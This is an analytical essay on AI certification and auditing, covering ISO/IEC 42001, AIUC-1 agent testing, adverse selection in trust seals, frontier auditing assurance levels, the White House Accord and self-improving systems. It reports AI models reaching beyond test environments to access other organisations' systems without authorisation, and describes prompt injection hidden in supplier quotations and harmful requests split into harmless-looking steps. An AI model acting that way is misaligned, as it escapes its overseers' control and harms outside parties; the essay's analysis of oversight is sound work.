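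According to Sensiba, an American firm that certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the accreditation body ANAB first accredited a certifier for this work in September 2024, ten months before ISO/IEC 42006 set requirements for certifiers. A hospital shown an early certificate could reasonably ask whether the certifier has since met those requirements.

ISO/IEC 42006 should make certificates more consistent, but it applies to audits of management systems. ISO says the standard can also form part of a wider scheme for certifying AI products, which would be governed by a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065.

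### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, wrote it and sells certification against it. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society.

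The purchasing agent would fail on privacy if it revealed one supplier's prices to another, and on security if it obeyed an instruction that a supplier had hidden in a quotation (prompt injection). Safety covers harmful outputs and actions, such as an order that causes a large financial loss. Reliability covers invented facts and, as the Cloud Security Alliance notes, unauthorised use of tools. Accountability covers who approved the agent, what the logs record, and what staff will do when it fails. The society domain covers wider harms, including biased decisions and use of the agent in cyberattacks.

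An auditor reviews the company's evidence on all six domains, and testers attack the agent. Mindgard describes a library of more than 5,000 scenarios drawn from real failures, and human testers who try unscripted sequences of attacks. The certificate lasts 12 months, but the agent must pass new technical tests every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard quarterly, and in January 2026 it added many controls for voice agents. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) goes further and proposes replacing static certificates with a signal updated through monitoring.

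Passing all 5,000 scenarios would not show that the purchasing agent never fails. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations it will meet, the hospital could be 95% confident that the agent fails less than about 0.06% of the time (3 divided by 5,000). At 2,000 orders a week, that still allows about one failure a week. The scenarios are not a random sample, however, so their number matters less than whether they fit the agent. Because they are deliberately hard, the agent may do better in ordinary use, but many are variants of the same attack, and some may involve tools it doesn't have.

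Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit for testing, and with which tools and data. The vendor also chooses the auditor, and an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. According to Mindgard, AIUC hasn't published what happens after a failed quarterly test, so a buyer can't be sure how quickly a failing agent would lose its certificate.

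AIUC also arranges insurance for certified agents. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers have a long record of making products safer, from testing electrical appliances to crash-testing cars. If AIUC loses money when a certified agent fails, it has a reason to test agents properly.

But that reason is weaker than it sounds. Mindgard reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies, a partner company pays the claims, and AIUC earns commission, some of which may depend on low losses. Vendors can also get the certificate without buying the insurance, and then AIUC loses only some of its reputation if there is a failure. AIUC also writes the standard, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and, according to Zeltser, runs the technical tests, though Mindgard says the auditor is responsible for them. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating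 agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, can get accreditation from an outside body.

In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' institute that governs SOC 2. The two bodies describe their joint offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026).

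The combination makes sense because an agent that resists every attack is still unsafe if a former employee can log in to the server that stores its passwords. A SOC 2 examination can find that kind of weakness, but on its own it would miss the hidden instruction in the quotation. Calling the combination "comprehensive" is too generous, because testing one vendor's agent would not reveal a group failure like the glove shortage. The partnership also doesn't remove the conflicts of interest, since vendors choose their SOC 2 auditors too. Zeltser says that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened SOC 2's credibility.

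### The argument for certifying outcomes

None of these credentials requires evidence that anybody is better off because of the AI. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that certification should provide it. Their argument has three premises:

1. Buyers cannot tell trustworthy AI from imitations, so the market does not reward developers for being careful.
2. Evaluators mostly test models and their outputs, but trust depends on what happens when people use the whole system.
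3. Existing measures track the avoidance of harm and neglect benefit, so companies have little reason to do more than the minimum.

They conclude that independent bodies should certify the real-world outcomes of deployed systems, including benefits, in a form that buyers can compare.

Buyers can partly protect themselves without a certificate. A hospital can try the purchasing agent for a month, ask other hospitals about it, or make the vendor liable for losses. These methods work for frequent, visible faults such as wrong orders, but not for rare or hidden ones, where buyers most need a certifier. Buyers may also not care enough about trustworthiness to reward it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that price, convenience, speed and brand still drive many decisions, and say that certificates must therefore become part of procurement rules, investors' checks and insurance pricing. This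 is a large concession, because it means that even an accurate certificate won't by itself make buyers reward trustworthy systems.

The complaint about testing models in isolation is mostly right. AIUC-1 is a partial exception because it tests running agents, but its testers observe how an agent responds to attacks and don't measure its effects on people. However, outcomes are a difficult basis for a certificate. A hospital's spending may fall because its purchasing agent is good or because gloves got cheaper. *Designing Quality Certificates*, a study of eBay, describes the trade-off. Results such as customer ratings are more relevant to buyers, but sellers may make less effort if qualifying depends heavily on luck. In 2016, eBay removed most customer reports from the criteria for its top-seller badge and added direct measures of what sellers do, such as fast shipping, which is the opposite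 of what Papakonstantinou and colleagues recommend for AI.

Evidence about outcomes also arrives late, and a new system has none. This is a serious limitation for frontier models, because nobody should wait for the worst outcomes before deciding whether to rely on the system.

A company could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and the NIST framework with a product that helps nobody. But the hospital can usually find out whether the purchasing agent saves money, and has a strong reason to, so a certifier adds more by checking what the hospital can't see. The case for certifying benefit is stronger when the person affected isn't the buyer. A patient or someone claiming a disability payment, for example, may have no say in whether the system is used.

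Certifying benefit could also let a system's savings offset its leaks, much as a high total can hide a safety failure in the AIWS rating. Papakonstantinou and colleagues partly avoid this by requiring a minimum level of safety and asking for evidence of benefit only in the higher tiers. They modelled the tiers on LEED, a rating system for green buildings that gives partial credit across several criteria. Partial credit works well enough for water and energy use, but extending it to dangerous faults would be a mistake.

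Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare ten existing instruments to show that something is missing. None of the ten combines sound governance, limits on risk, verified benefit and a clear signal to the market. They rate ISO/IEC 42001 "strong" on assurance but "none" on market signalling. The second rating seems too harsh, because companies like Fieldguide advertise their certificates. They chose the ten for variety and left out others, including AIUC-1, so the comparison can't show that no scheme combines all four.

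Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer two further objections, the first being that companies lack the means to measure outcomes. They reply that frontier developers already have test results, logs and incident records, which certifiers could standardise and verify. This is a good answer for the lowest tier, but most of this evidence concerns harm, so the higher tiers would need new measurements. The second objection is that elected governments should set the rules. The paper proposes that certification work alongside the law and inform buyers while legislation is still being developed. It cites a Connecticut law, signed in June 2026, that creates a pilot programme in which independent organisations verify AI systems against goals set by the state.

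The best precedent for advocates of AI certification is SOC 2, which was voluntary until large buyers began to insist on it. This shows that a credential can spread without a law requiring it, but not that companies with a SOC 2 report protect data better than those without one.

### How much a certificate should change a buyer's mind

Suppose 1,000 AI systems apply for a certificate, and 100 of them are untrustworthy. The certifier passes 95% of the trustworthy systems and 30% of the untrustworthy ones, so 855 trustworthy and 30 untrustworthy systems get certificates. Insisting on a certificate therefore cuts a buyer's risk of getting an untrustworthy system from 10% to 3.4%.

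In a voluntary scheme, developers decide whether to apply. If 20% of the 900 good systems apply and 60% of the 100 bad ones do, the certifier passes 171 of the 180 good applicants and 18 of the 60 bad ones. Bad systems then make up 9.5% of certified systems and 10.1% of uncertified ones, so a buyer learns almost nothing from the certificate, even though the certifier is as accurate as before.

This is **adverse selection**: the systems that seek the certificate are worse than average. It can happen because a developer with a good reputation doesn't need a badge, while one with something to hide benefits greatly from it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives the general condition from Bayes' rule. A certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if

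P(certified | trustworthy) > P(certified | untrustworthy).

Each of these probabilities is the chance of applying multiplied by the chance of passing. In the example, the certificate becomes evidence that a system is untrustworthy once untrustworthy systems are more than about 3.2 times as likely to apply as trustworthy ones (0.95 ÷ 0.30).

A stricter test can compensate for bad systems being more likely to apply. Even if they were three times as likely to apply, the share of bad systems among those certified would return to 3.4% if the certifier passed only 10% of them. Strictness may also deter bad applicants, who have little reason to pay for a test they expect to fail.

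Another remedy is for buyers to require the certificate, so that everyone applies. The lack of a certificate then becomes informative too. In the version of the example where all 1,000 systems are submitted, 115 fail, and 70 of those (61%) are untrustworthy. This is a good reason to require certificates in procurement rules, provided that the test is sound.

### Evidence from online trust seals

Edelman looked for adverse selection among websites that displayed "trust" seals to reassure visitors. The study covered about half a million of the most popular sites and two certifiers, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. To judge which sites deserved trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. Its software gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

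| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy | Share | Share among sites without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. They were still significantly worse when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, to test whether TRUSTe's members did worse because their sites were more complex and so had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. BBBOnLine's members look better than average, but the difference is based on only three bad sites and is not statistically significant.

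The certifier TRUSTe relied mainly on websites' statements about themselves and charged them up to $7,999 a year. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. BBBOnLine, the other certifier, examined applicants in more detail, but it was slow and had issued only 631 privacy certificates. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

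TRUSTe's membership also became less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and that worse sites could then profit from it until users noticed. The trend may be overstated, because Edelman judged past members by their recent behaviour and may have missed dishonest sites that had already closed.

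SiteAdvisor's tests didn't match TRUSTe's rules, which allowed members to offer adware and send large amounts of email. So the study shows that the seal was a poor guide to what visitors cared about, but it doesn't show that members broke the rules. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so he had some interest in showing that its data revealed what the seals missed.

These results are a reason to be suspicious of AI certificates, but they don't show that AI certificates are equally bad. The incentives are similar, since vendors pay for certification and buyers can't easily check the result. Buyers may also expect more than the rules require, as a hospital would if it took an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that an agent behaves well. But testers attack an agent before it gets an AIUC-1 certificate, whereas TRUSTe mostly took its members' word. Many buyers of AI agents are also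 companies that can read an audit report, while few website visitors would read one.

It is too early to be reassured by the quality of the first certified companies. KPMG and other well-known firms have AIUC-1 certificates, but TRUSTe also began with reputable members. Certification will be tested when less careful vendors apply and certifiers have to choose between turning them away and taking their fees.

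Researchers could repeat Edelman's study for AI by comparing certified and uncertified agents that do similar work. Since June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance has let companies in its public registry display an AIUC-1 mark, which would help identify the certified agents. Testing both groups independently, as SiteAdvisor did for websites, would be harder. Until someone does this, a hospital will learn more by asking which agent, tools and model version the certifier tested and requesting the latest quarterly results than by counting a vendor's certificates.

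## Independent auditing of frontier developers

A hospital that buys a purchasing agent with an AIUC-1 certificate still depends on the developer of the frontier model the agent runs on, even though the hospital has no contract with that developer. The developer can change the model at any time and holds most of the evidence about what the model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI, proposes that independent auditors verify such developers' claims about safety and security and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information".

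An audit that only verified a developer's claims would reward companies for promising little. A developer that claims only to have "tested the model for biological risks" would pass if it ran one weak test, so the auditor must also evaluate whether the testing was good enough. Auditors need inside information for both tasks. An outsider using the public product can't tell whether the company left its worst results out of a report, and the company can't publish everything because some details would help attackers.

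There is some evidence that outside scrutiny helps. Government AI institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. But these developers had agreed to the tests, and audits also have to work when a company would rather hide its problems.

### Why audit the whole company

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company that made it. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an "abstraction error" and describes four ways to make one. The auditor may test the flagship product while a riskier version, perhaps one without safeguards, runs only inside the company. The company may change how the audited model behaves by giving it a new tool or relaxing a filter. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat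 helps with it after other software has split the job into steps that look harmless. Finally, strong protections on the public service achieve little if thieves can copy the model from a poorly secured server and run it without those protections.

Recent incidents support the concern about what happens inside companies. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that in four cases, Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. An auditor who looked only at released products would have had no reason to examine those environments.

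The proposal has auditors examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes decisions about safety and how. Hardware matters partly because it can reveal work the company hasn't disclosed. If a company's chips could have done 100 units of work in a quarter and its records account for only 80, the auditor should ask about the other 20. The chips may have been idle, or the company may have used them to train a model it didn't report.

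Auditors have no standard method for combining these findings into a verdict. They cannot say, for example, how much a secure data centre should count against a culture of cutting corners, and *Frontier AI Auditing* leaves that question to future research. Until there is a method, separate findings on models, hardware and governance would be more useful than a single judgment on the company, which, like an average score, can hide a weakness in one area.

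### The eight principles

The proposal has eight design principles:

1. **Scope of risks.** Auditors cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Slower changes to society, such as people losing skills, are outside the scope.
2. **Organisational perspective.** Auditors examine the company as a whole and relate findings about any one model to it.
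3. **Levels of assurance.** Every report states how much confidence readers can place in its conclusions.
4. **Access.** Auditors see as much as their conclusions require, under protections such as secure rooms and monitored laptops.
5. **Continuous monitoring.** Conclusions come with conditions and lapse when those conditions no longer hold.
6. **Independent experts.** Auditors have no stake in the result, and a lead auditor brings in specialists where needed.
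7. **Rigour.** Auditors choose their own methods, can widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected, and document the work so that others can repeat it.
8. **Clarity.** Reports give the scope, exclusions, conclusions and reasoning. The board gets the full version and the public at least a summary.

Some of these principles conflict. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the developers or own shares in them, so requiring strict independence would exclude much of an already small pool of experts. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a compromise in which lead auditors cannot own shares in the company, but recent employees can do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. This seems reasonable, although a lead auditor who doesn't understand the technical work will have trouble supervising it.

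Access also conflicts with clarity, because an auditor who sees more secrets can publish less, and readers of a redacted summary have to take more on trust. When METR, an independent evaluator, assessed Anthropic in November 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Under the proposal, the auditor would confirm that the public summary is fair, and disputes over redactions would go to arbitration. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it is withholding, as financial auditors sometimes do. Otherwise, a company could improve its report by hiding information.

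### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, measure how confident auditors can be in their findings, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could be very confident that a company is dangerous.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Deception it could rule out | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Most of what the company says | None | Already achievable |
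| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, decision records, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving | Cherry-picked test results, but no sustained concealment | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Possibly early 2027 |
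| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware itself | That nobody has invented a wholly new method of evasion | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors can switch off a system's safety filters and run tests that the company hasn't seen. After three weeks, they might report no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding would be useful, but a more skilled tester might have found the capability, and the company might have a more dangerous system that it never mentioned. Under some standards in other industries, an examination this light would not count as an audit.

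AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, compare its written policies with what staff describe, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Sampling is good at catching careless mistakes. If a company has 40 internal systems, 4 of them with serious faults, auditors who examine 10 at random have a 70% chance of picking at least one faulty system. But that chance drops to zero if the company knows about the faults and leaves those four systems off the list the auditors sample from.

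AAL-3 is meant to close this gap by giving auditors broad access to the company for several years. They would account for all major uses of computing power, follow important decisions as the company makes them, and see internal messages about safety. A determined company might still deceive them by tampering with the monitoring equipment. AAL-4 auditors would also check for tampering, including by destroying sample chips to look for alterations, and would offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares this level to the verification of arms control treaties, and suggests that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

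The readiness dates for the two highest levels look optimistic. They assume large investments would begin soon, and some of the necessary tools were at an early stage. One system that lets auditors test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets had been tried with Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. The proposal describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

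Even the audits recommended for the leading companies would not detect a company determined to deceive. This limitation may be acceptable while most failures come from haste and poor organisation, but it becomes harder to accept as models get more dangerous and competition gives companies more reason to conceal problems.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to auditing. The proposal's estimates, which are very uncertain, put the cost at $300,000–$600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. These are small sums for a company that trains frontier models. Developers have more reason to worry about leaked secrets and unwelcome findings.

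Each level also combines several requirements, and an audit may meet some but not others. An auditor might have full access to a model's inner workings for two weeks but never speak to an employee, which fits none of the four levels. A company could then advertise "AAL-3 access" even though the audit as a whole offered much less assurance. Rating each audit at the level of its weakest part would prevent this.

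### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX. According to Mascellino, the two-page accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

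1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

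The structure is sensible, and closer to an audit of a company than a test of a model. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, quoted in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), presented it as a start that the whole industry could agree on. The six signatories do not include any Chinese developer, or Microsoft and Amazon, which also have safety policies for frontier models.

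The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed to the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" for the independent board committee to have met to review compliance.

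The auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that hires one on 31 December will have a month before its board committee is due to meet. That is enough time for a quick AAL-1 audit if the auditor starts immediately, but far too little for AAL-2. The minimum standards are due on the same day as the board meeting, so auditors could spend January assessing controls before the company has decided what those controls must achieve. The first board reviews will therefore probably rely mostly on what the companies say about themselves.

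The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September, it was to assess whether the controls work. In December, the White House said the companies would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The wording may just be loose, but an auditor who monitors safety becomes one of the controls and can't independently assess whether that monitoring works.

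Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out other omissions in the accord. It doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore both keep a promise to hire an external auditor, but with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls and ask it to look at a single chatbot, while the other might give an experienced evaluator months of access to everything.

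Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as Desai discloses, so it would gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited. The accounting firm EY also has an interest, since it sells audits and risk consulting, and its paper *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) advises boards to oversee AI more actively. *Frontier AI Auditing* is not disinterested either, since its many co-authors include people from organisations that evaluate or certify AI, among them METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the company behind AIUC-1.

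These interests don't affect the criticism of the accord much, because anyone can read two pages and see that the definitions are missing. They matter more for the proposed solutions, because accredited firms will tend to favour requirements that they meet and newer competitors don't. To Desai's credit, the article also says that experience in assurance doesn't qualify someone to assess every aspect of an AI system, and that auditing must remain affordable for smaller developers.

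### What happens when companies choose and pay their auditors

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor the same incentive to be lenient as in AIUC-1 certification, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to get an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor.

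Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. Over two years, they compared 473 plants, which they had randomly divided into a control group that kept the old system and a treatment group. In the treatment group they made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
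- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They had independent engineers repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors in the control group reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particulates, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. Across pollutants, 29% of the readings falsely showed compliance. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, which implies a rate of about 6%. The plants they audited reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

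The regulator had already certified the auditors, so a lack of credentials doesn't explain the false reports. Some audit firms worked in both groups, and they reported more truthfully in the treatment group, where plants no longer chose or paid them and somebody checked their work.

The temptation could be even greater for AI auditors because they have so few potential clients. In other fields, a common rule of thumb is that an auditor's independence is in doubt if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. If a firm audited only the six signatories and earned the same amount from each, every client would provide about 17% of its fees, so the firm would need other work to meet the usual limit. Losing a client would also mean losing one of the few places where its staff can study frontier models.

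Other features of the trial are harder to apply to AI audits. An engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but there is no such limit for how much a model may help with a cyberattack. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Two competent teams may also get different results because one is better at drawing out what the model can do, so a disagreement between auditors would be weaker evidence of dishonesty than it was in Gujarat.

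Random assignment is also less practical when only a few organisations can do the work, and some of them may know a lot about cybersecurity but little about biology. Developers would be reluctant to show their most valuable secrets to an auditor they hadn't chosen, and under a voluntary accord they can refuse. The plants in Gujarat cut pollution when audits became more honest, probably in part because a regulator could punish them, but a board committee might read an honest report about an AI company and do nothing.

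The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial doesn't show which parts are essential. But AI companies could copy some of it without new laws. The six signatories could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose each company's auditor from a list of qualified firms, allowing objections for conflicts of interest. A second team could then repeat a random fifth of the tests. If each audit cost $1 million, this would add roughly $200,000 per company. A bigger obstacle than the cost is that the second team would need the same access as the first.

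*Frontier AI Auditing* also prefers payment models that avoid direct dependence on the audited company, but requires them only from AAL-3 upwards. For AAL-2, it would have auditors disclose their terms, diversify their income, and wait before moving between audit firms and developers. The experience in Gujarat suggests that this is too lenient. The AAL-2 audits recommended for leading developers would keep the payment arrangement that failed there, even though auditors at that level already have to assume that the company isn't deceiving them.

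The proposal calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, which is also when the signatories are due to have hired their auditors. If those contracts follow the usual model, changing that model later will be harder, because the auditors will have clients they don't want to lose.

### Who should oversee the auditors

Companies in the United States still pay their own financial auditors. After accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar body for AI. It would be a non-profit so that it could pay staff more than a government agency can. Its standards would need government approval, and it could fine auditors or revoke their credentials. Several governments could appoint board members, which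 would make it harder for any one of them to control the body.

Such a body could address the problem seen in Gujarat by having a second auditor repeat some of the work. But it would probably need legislation, and an overseer funded by the AI industry might become lenient too. Under the proposal, companies, insurers and philanthropists would meanwhile pay for public reports on audit quality, including how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. The reports would be inexpensive and could begin immediately, but an unfavorable one would matter only if customers or investors cared about it.

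Accreditation deals mainly with competence. Under the proposed scheme, auditors would earn a basic credential and could add specialities such as biosecurity. Unaccredited people could still work on parts of an audit, which would let academics contribute while they learn. This is a good way to expand the pool of auditors, but the example of Gujarat's certified auditors shows that accreditation can't replace checks on honesty.

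The British government's roadmap for third-party assurance takes a slower approach. The government decided that the market wasn't ready for accreditation of assurance firms, so it planned to convene experts to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for assurance work, as steps towards professional certification. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Better methods would help, because auditors can't be held to a standard that nobody knows how to test, but a voluntary code would do much less to counter an auditor's fear of losing a client.

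American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not make them hire an auditor. Connecticut's pilot programme for independent verification does more to develop the verifier's role. An audit of compliance with state laws would also be limited to the risks those laws address. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and omit social harms such as emotional dependence.

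A federal bill drafted by Anthropic, which became public in October 2026, would let evaluators work without a licence. A reasonable argument for this is that the field is young, some of the best evaluators are small organisations, and a licensing exam written today might test methods that will be obsolete in a year. But without licensing, a developer that dislikes a strict evaluator can look for a more accommodating one, and no authority can stop that evaluator from practising by revoking its licence.

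Requiring a licence only from the lead auditor who signs the report would avoid most of this trade-off. Anyone could still test models, publish findings and work on audits, but the person responsible for the conclusion would have a licence to lose. Lead auditors would also need legal protection for honest findings, since a small audit firm could hardly afford to be sued by a developer over a report that lowered the developer's share price. *Frontier AI Auditing* would make this protection conditional on following good practice, so a careless auditor could still be liable.

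## Systems that improve themselves: how long an assessment stays valid

Even an honest auditor with full access can only report on a system as it was during the audit, so the value of the report depends on how much the system changes afterwards.

### Three assumptions behind ordinary assurance

Version 1.2 of the Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Trust Standards* (2026) lists three assumptions on which conventional assurance depends and which recursive self-improvement breaks:

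1. The system stays the same between assessments.
2. People initiate any change to it, so others can observe the change.
3. People make the decisions.

Even AI systems that don't improve themselves can change after they are assessed. A company that sells an AI purchasing agent to hospitals, for example, may update it every month, but the company knows about those updates and can tell the certifier. If the agent rewrites its own ordering rules overnight, the company may find out only when the orders look different.

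The second assumption confuses who makes a change with whether anyone can see it. An engineer can forget to report an edit to a live system, and a developer can log every edit that an AI system makes to its own code. AI-made changes are harder to observe when there are too many for anyone to read, or when the system changes without editing code, for example by saving notes that it later acts on.

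The third assumption still partly holds. People at the leading companies choose what AI research to do, but AI carries out more and more of the steps. Nguyễn repeats a warning from Anthropic that small flaws in one model's aims could grow as that model builds the next. Assessors might miss this if they compared each version only with the one before, so they should also compare it with a much older one.

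How long a rating stays valid depends partly on whether a system changes itself or helps to build a successor. When Anthropic uses its model Claude to help train a new model, the old one doesn't change, so a rating of it would still be accurate. Using Claude this way does change how quickly the company can produce new models, which a rating of one model doesn't cover. The Forum wrote its rule on lapsed ratings for systems that change themselves, but most of the evidence so far is about companies whose models help build successors.

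### When a rating should lapse

The **Non-Extrapolation Principle** is the Forum's answer to the first assumption. Its argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Assessors' evidence is about a system with the capabilities it had when they tested it.
2. That evidence doesn't show that the system would be trustworthy with greater capabilities.
3. A self-improving system can gain capabilities after the assessment.
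4. Its rating should therefore lapse when it passes its **capability ceiling**, the highest level of capability at which assessors have tested and approved it, until they verify it again.

The second step holds only for safeguards that work because the system is too weak to defeat them. A poorly protected payment server may be safe from a purchasing agent that can't write code, and unsafe once the agent learns how. But if the hospital's bank refuses every payment above the limit, it will still refuse them after the agent gets better at comparing offers. A certificate could list which of its conclusions depend on the system lacking some ability. Those would lapse first, and the hospital could keep relying on the others.

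A bigger difficulty is that tests show what a system can do, but rarely what it can't. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but would have needed harder ones to establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on trends and on information from Anthropic. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

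Assessors of a frontier model can record only the highest level they have observed, which may be well below the highest the model can reach. Suppose they discover in the fifth month of a certificate that the purchasing agent has always been able to break into other computers. The rating should lapse even though the agent has not changed, because the recorded maximum was too low.

### What counts as a change in capability

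Standard 10 requires a new assessment after any change in a self-modifying system's capabilities. Elsewhere in version 1.2, the rating lapses when the system passes its ceiling, or upon "any detected capability change", while a certificate needs reassessment after a "major system change". These rules conflict if, for example, the purchasing agent gets slightly better at reading Portuguese invoices. Its capabilities have changed, but not in a major way, and it probably hasn't passed any ceiling that matters. The strictest rule would also void the rating if the agent got worse at reading them.

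Performance can also improve while the model stays the same. Nguyễn acknowledges that a system can do better by "thinking" for longer when someone uses it. Suppose an agent solves a certain kind of hacking problem 20% of the time and can tell when it has succeeded. If its owner pays for enough computing time to make ten independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A better prompt or a new tool, such as a web browser, can have a similar effect.

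If changes to an agent's instructions, tools or computing time all count as capability changes, a hospital could void its agent's rating by editing the instructions. If only retraining counts, a developer could greatly increase what a certified system can do without telling anyone. A reasonable compromise would be to certify a range of uses. Assessors would name the model, the permitted tools and the maximum computing time per task, then test the agent at the top of that range with the best prompts they can write. Changes within the range would leave the certificate valid. But someone may later write a much better prompt, so the certificate should also name a few dangerous capabilities whose discovery would void it.

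### Letting verification set the pace

The Forum's **Pace Principle** limits how fast a system may improve. The reasoning behind it is roughly this:

1. Relying on a new capability is justified only after someone has verified that the system can be trusted with it.
2. If capability grows faster than verification, more and more of what the system can do is unverified.
3. Developers can slow the growth of capability, whereas hurried verification is unreliable.
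4. Capability should therefore grow no faster than people can verify it.

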